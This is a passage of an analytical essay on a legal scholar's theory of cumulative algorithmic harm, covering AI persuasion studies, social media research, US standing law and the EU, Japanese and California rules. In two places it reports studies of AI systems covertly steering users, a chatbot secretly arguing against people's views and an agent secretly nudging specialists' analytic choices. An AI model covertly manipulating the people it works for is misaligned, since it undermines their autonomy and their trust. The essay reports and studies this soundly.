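Lu writes that one manipulation may be harmless while a hundred can shape a person's decisions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to testing this directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up;
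- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This counts against Lu's view but isn't conclusive. The chatbot couldn't make its arguments until the subject came up, so some participants may have seen them only a few times. And a shift of one point could decide a close election if a company pushed everyone in the same direction, though the effect would then add up across people rather than within one person's mind.

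Persuasion also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In a rough model where nudges add up and 40% of their influence survives each month, the total influence of monthly nudges would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times that of a single nudge. With daily nudges that faded at the same rate, it would level off at about 33 times. Real attitudes are unlikely to behave this neatly, but the arithmetic suggests that frequency matters a great deal. Lu's claim is much more plausible for a feed that someone opens every day than for an occasional targeted advertisement.

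Hidden influence may also work better on people who have no settled view and are delegating part of their work. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. The researchers had secretly set the agent to favour one of two defensible options at each decision. The specialists chose the favoured option in 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, only 15% of them mentioned the agent in any answer. This is quite close to what Lu means by an intangible effect.

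The largest measured effects come from open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. They attribute its advantage to supplying more information, faster. Lu probably should not count this as a harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Lu describes autonomy as choosing without "undue" intervention, and she needs something like Simon's distinction to say what is undue, because otherwise any good argument would count as undermining autonomy.

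Lu's other main example of accumulation is social media. She writes that algorithmic harms have contributed to widespread mental health problems among teenagers, but concedes that the causal link is hard to establish. Researchers still disagree about that link. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies, in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, but took the potential for harm to individuals seriously.

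Experiments and natural experiments give Lu more support. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports that paying people to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 American election improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and paying people to leave Instagram improved it by 0.04. These average effects are small, most participants were adults, and the effects on vulnerable users may be larger. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times from 2004 and finds that students' mental health worsened after it arrived.

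For most of that period, however, Facebook had no news feed, let alone an algorithmically ranked one. Braghieri and colleagues' evidence suggests that students were harmed by comparing themselves unfavourably with others. If so, some of the damage comes from social media itself, and a law aimed at ranking algorithms would not address it.

### Why American courts resist intangible harms

In an article that Gizmodo carried, Lu wrote that harms that build slowly are hard to address under current legal standards. One of the main obstacles in American federal courts is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury before a court will hear the case.

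The leading decision, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned a crude automated system. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and added an alert to the credit reports of those who matched. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing his alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but no business had seen them.

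The Court accepted that an injury can be intangible if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or disclosure of private information. The risk of future harm alone does not normally justify damages. A company that reveals a sensitive inference about someone may therefore cause an injury that a court would recognise, but one that stores the inference or uses it to choose advertisements probably does not.

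Aggregate harms are harder to sue over under this rule than intangible ones. Each member of a class needs a concrete injury to recover damages, so 6,332 people whose injuries don't qualify individually cannot recover by combining them. Lu's argument depends on adding such injuries up. Citron and Solove think courts should stop requiring proof of harm in every privacy case, particularly when a lawsuit is meant to deter companies rather than compensate victims.

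A plaintiff with standing still has to prove her case. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Margot Kaminski explains that AI harms strain traditional liability law because they tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and may not have happened yet. A patient who missed out on a nurse's help because of the health algorithm has suffered a concrete loss and could plausibly get into court. But she would first have to learn that the software had underestimated her needs, and then show that an accurate score would have gotten her into the program. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, and regulators can often act without waiting for an injured person to sue.

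## How the law should respond to algorithmic harms

Lu turns to regulation because lawsuits work poorly for harms that victims don't notice. In the second half of the 2024 draft, Lu examines how the United States, the European Union and Japan deal with algorithmic harms, finds all three approaches inadequate, and proposes three duties for companies.

### What three legal systems miss

The United States has no general AI statute, so federal agencies apply older laws, most of which protect people as consumers. Lu calls this "legal consumerism". For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers a lender whose AI gives people lower credit scores because of their age or colour. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act covers some harms that these laws miss by banning deceptive and unfair practices. Selling biased software as bias-free is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes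 substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

In Lu's view, these laws miss manipulation based on inferences, discrimination through proxies for race or sex, and interfaces designed for addictive use. They also do little for groups, or for people who are not customers of the company that harms them. But American law is better equipped to handle small harms than these gaps suggest. As Lu notes in a footnote, the FTC accepts that minor harm to many consumers can add up to substantial injury, so it already has a concept of aggregate harm, at least across people. The agency mostly lacks a way to find such cases, which is a better argument for disclosure than for a new definition of harm.

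The EU's AI Act (2024) sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants. It requires disclosure for others and leaves the rest alone. Lu objects that the Act assesses systems one at a time, when a feed or smart home device may seem harmless alone and still do damage alongside many others. She also criticises the Act for permitting most commercial face recognition in public places, and for banning manipulation only when it is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

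Lu is partly wrong about manipulation. A recital to the EU AI Act explains that significant harm includes harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could count many small nudges together, though it would still have to prove that their combined harm was significant. Mei and Sag (2025) dispute a more basic part of Lu's account, her portrayal of the EU as a defender of fundamental rights. They compare five areas of AI regulation and conclude that the EU's rules are "not meaningfully rights-based". The EU has also moved to postpone most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

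Japan relied on voluntary guidelines when Lu was writing. She admires their breadth, especially that of a 2022 guideline that encouraged companies to publish information about how they govern AI. But the guidelines do not specify which harms a company should address, and they are not binding. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no penalties, so Lu's main criticism still applies.

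Lu's comparison is somewhat uneven because she judges the United States by its general laws, the EU mostly by one statute and Japan mostly by its guidelines, although both the EU and Japan have binding data protection laws. She argues that other EU laws cannot make up for the AI Act's gaps because enforcing them depends on someone noticing the harm. This is fair, but it applies to almost any law, including the ones she proposes.

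### Three duties, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that scores job applicants' enthusiasm from their faces and voices in video interviews. One applicant's face is partly paralysed after a stroke, and the tool marks her down.

Lu's first duty is an impact assessment. A company would:

1. estimate how many people the system affects;
2. check for harm to their privacy, autonomy, equality and safety;
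3. check for harm to particular groups;
4. consider how these harms add up, including with harms from other systems;
5. look for less harmful alternatives, such as predicting something else or changing the business model;
6. analyse how feasible each alternative is;
7. explain its choice;
8. document how it reduces the remaining harm and whether this works.

The company would do this before release and continue afterwards, because systems and their uses change. A designated employee, whom Lu calls an algorithmic controller, would be responsible for it, and the company would periodically report to a regulator any systems with significant harms.

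The fourth step is the most original and the hardest. If the applicant applies to ten employers who judge interviews independently, and has a 20% chance with each, her chance of at least one job offer is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten follow the same tool, her chance is only 20%, because one result decides all ten applications. No single employer would see this, since each has rejected her only once, but the vendor could if it keeps the scores.

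It therefore matters who has to do the assessment. In the draft's abstract, Lu puts the duty on "AI developers", although the body also mentions companies that adopt AI. In the later abstract, Lu puts it on "AI actors", which seems to include both the vendor and the employers. That is an improvement, but if the ten employers buy similar tools from different vendors, only a regulator that combines their reports could spot the pattern. Lu does not explain how to measure cumulative harm or how much of it should keep a product off the market.

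The second duty is to respect individual rights. Companies would need people's consent before using emotion recognition, biometric surveillance or profiling of children. People could opt out of behavioural marketing and hypernudging. Those who refuse should not get worse service or higher prices. If our applicant refused, the company would have to offer her an ordinary interview, though she may well consent to the tool anyway to avoid seeming difficult.

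Some of these rules fit Lu's theory badly. People are unlikely to opt out of hypernudging if it works because they do not notice it. Lu would also let people opt in to designs that exploit their vulnerabilities and make their health worse. It is hard to see why anyone who understood such a design should consent to it, and a ban would be simpler. For automated decisions on jobs, housing and health care, she proposes "an opt-in right to object", which confuses two different rules. An opt-in rule would require an employer to ask for the applicant's consent first, while a right to object would apply only if the applicant objected.

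The third duty in the draft is disclosure. A label would mark the tool as AI that can cause harm. Before the interview, the applicant would receive notice of how the employer will use her data and what harm to expect, and she could learn the tool's logic and key parameters on request. A published summary of the assessment would let outsiders supervise the company.

If the company disclosed in the notice that the tool underrates people with facial paralysis, our applicant could refuse to be assessed by it. But the disclosure would also be close to an admission of illegal disability discrimination, so the company has a reason not to test for the problem. An independent audit would help, but Lu leaves auditing to future research.

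In the EU, this tool is already illegal. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. Lu lists emotion recognition among the systems that only require disclosure, which is wrong for this use. Under the duties she proposes, the vendor could keep selling the tool if it did the assessment, obtained consent and warned people.

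### Who pays for the harm

Lu says little about compensation. She wants the law to hold companies accountable and make them bear the costs of the harm they cause, but at the end of the draft she leaves tort law and remedies to later reforms. She does not say whether the vendor or the employer should pay our applicant, whether the applicant would have to show that anyone was careless, or how she could prove that an accurate score would have got her the job.

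Logue's proposal in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* is more specific. He sketches a federal compensation scheme for physical harm from AI, modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no ordinary lawsuits. From December 9, 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and let courts presume that it was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. The rules do not cover discrimination or loss of privacy. Neither approach would help someone who lost a job because of a bad algorithmic score.

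In the United States, courts are filling part of the gap. Jamison and Chelle (2026) argue in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that judges and juries are defining, case by case, what counts as responsible AI use.

Lu comes closest to discussing liability in *How the Take It Down Act tackles nonconsensual deepfake porn*, her 2025 commentary on a federal law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and people who publish such images face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Lu calls the Act a "critical milestone" but criticises it for acting only after the damage has begun. Victims have to find the images, explain that they did not consent, and provide contact details that the Act does not guarantee to protect. Victims may also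 struggle to document their distress or lost work if the publisher denies causing harm.

Rosen (2025) points out that the Act created no right for victims to sue. Lu wants accountability to cover more perpetrators and platforms, but again does not say who would owe what to whom.

She also wants platforms to have incentives to find such images before anyone complains, but she worries that they will install crude, invasive filters that remove legitimate material. A duty to search would make such filters more common unless it came with a quick appeal process or penalties for wrongful removal.

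The Act is also an exception that supports her wider argument. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, while a bill to require impact assessments, first proposed in 2019, has not passed. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) attributes the Act's success to the harm being visible and easy to explain, and calls for ongoing impact assessments to address less visible harms, such as biased hiring by software.

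### Are her duties half measures?

Most of the relevant critics are responding to measures like Lu's rather than to her article. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, written before Lu's draft appeared, Kaminski (2023) argues that under risk regulation, regulators tend to assume that people will use a technology and consider only how to fix it. She also argues that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify, can make political choices look technical, and usually leaves victims uncompensated.

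Lu presents her harm-based approach as an alternative to risk regulation, but it relies mainly on impact assessments, as do the laws Kaminski criticises. A company can use Lu's typology to identify harms, but not to measure them. She also does not list abandoning the product among the alternatives a company must consider. In a related paper, *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) recommends adding elements of precaution and liability to risk regulation, and Lu's scheme could benefit from both.

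Hartzog, Richards and colleagues make a harsher criticism in *Against AI Half Measures*, published in the same issue of the *Florida Law Review* as Lu's article. They argue that transparency and individual control do too little on their own and can leave lawmakers thinking they have done enough. Their main example is facial recognition, where companies were collecting every face they could find online while lawmakers were asking for transparency, ethical principles and consent. They would keep procedural rules but back them with outright bans, duties of loyalty and care, and a right for individuals to sue.

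Lu anticipates this objection and concedes that banning or restricting some systems could protect people better, but she expects strong resistance from industry in the United States. She also argues that a single ban works poorly for harms that depend on context. In her view, procedural rules can lead to substantive ones, because lawmakers will learn from the assessments which practices to prohibit.

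This is plausible for harms that nobody understands yet, such as the combined effect of many feeds on a teenager, but much less plausible for our hiring tool. The EU did not need years of company reports to decide that employers should not score applicants' emotions. Lu also gives no example of a reporting duty that led to a ban. Companies could use the time spent on reporting to make a product too common to remove.

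The individual rights she proposes are the part of her scheme most open to criticism. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove argues that one person's choices about their data affect others, as when someone shares genetic data that reveals things about their relatives, and that people have neither the time nor the expertise to manage their data. Spending ten minutes a year on each of 500 organisations would take more than 80 hours. Automation can help a little. California, for example, requires businesses to honour a browser signal that opts people out of the sale of their data on every site they visit. But people still have to work out for themselves which uses are worth refusing.

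Lu acknowledges that people have trouble detecting and evaluating intangible harms, and relies on disclosure to help them. Solove would put more of the burden on organisations, for instance by requiring them to keep their records accurate whether or not anyone asks for a correction. Solove's approach seems right for most of the harms Lu describes. Individual rights are more useful in cases like our applicant's, where someone faces one important decision and knows about it.

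Other critics think the law should not single out AI at all. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson defends general law, such as tort and contract, because it lasts and applies to everyone. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), a commentary for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Lyons argues that a job candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the bias is a supervisor's or an algorithm's. Special rules, he writes, discourage companies from using AI that might be fairer than people, and favour large companies that can afford to comply. He prefers the approach of the Massachusetts attorney general, who issued guidance on how the state's existing consumer protection and discrimination laws apply to AI.

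Lyons's main example is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires care to avoid discrimination in important decisions. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect on June 30, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

Lu proposes no new liability, so only the point about compliance costs applies to her directly. That point is serious, because eight-step assessments would be a heavy burden for a small start-up. Lyons is also right that the harm is the same, but victims are less likely to discover it when software causes it. A supervisor who rejects Black candidates may leave emails and witnesses, while our applicant may not even know that software scored her. Lyons notes that AI systems can be tested and improved in ways people generally cannot, which is a good reason to require the testing.

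### What California adopted

California's privacy regulator has come closer to Lu's scheme than any other American authority. When Lu wrote her draft, she could cite only the regulator's 2023 proposal, which would have let people opt out of behavioural advertising, profiling at work and school, and the use of their data to train automated systems. The final rules are considerably narrower than that proposal. They took effect in January 2026, and those on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

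| | Lu's proposal | California's final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Systems subject to notice and choice | AI that may harm privacy, autonomy, equality or safety | Systems that make decisions on lending, housing, education, work or health care without meaningful human involvement |
| Assessment | Before release and continuously, including cumulative harm | Before use, with a review at least every three years and after major changes |
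| Individual choice | Opt-in for emotion recognition, opt-out for behavioural marketing | Opt-out, with exceptions |
| Notice | Use of AI, use of data and expected harms | Purpose, how the system works and people's rights |
| Public reporting | A summary of the assessment | None, though the regulator receives basic information and can demand the full assessment |

An employer in California could avoid the notice and opt-out rules for our hiring tool by having a recruiter review each score, if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score and has the authority to overrule it. If the employer lets the tool decide alone, it has to notify applicants and explain how the tool works. But it can refuse opt-outs if it uses the tool only to judge whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer first decides for itself whether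 it meets these conditions, and our applicant would have to persuade the regulator that the employer was wrong.

The rules on assessments are stronger. The vendor would need its own assessment if it trained emotion recognition software on Californians' personal information, which is close to what Lu's term "AI actors" implies. But neither company would have to consider what happens to a person when ten employers use the same tool to reject them.

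Lu chose procedural rules partly because she expected them to meet less resistance than bans. But in California, even the new opt-out met heavy opposition from business, and the regulator dropped behavioural advertising from it.
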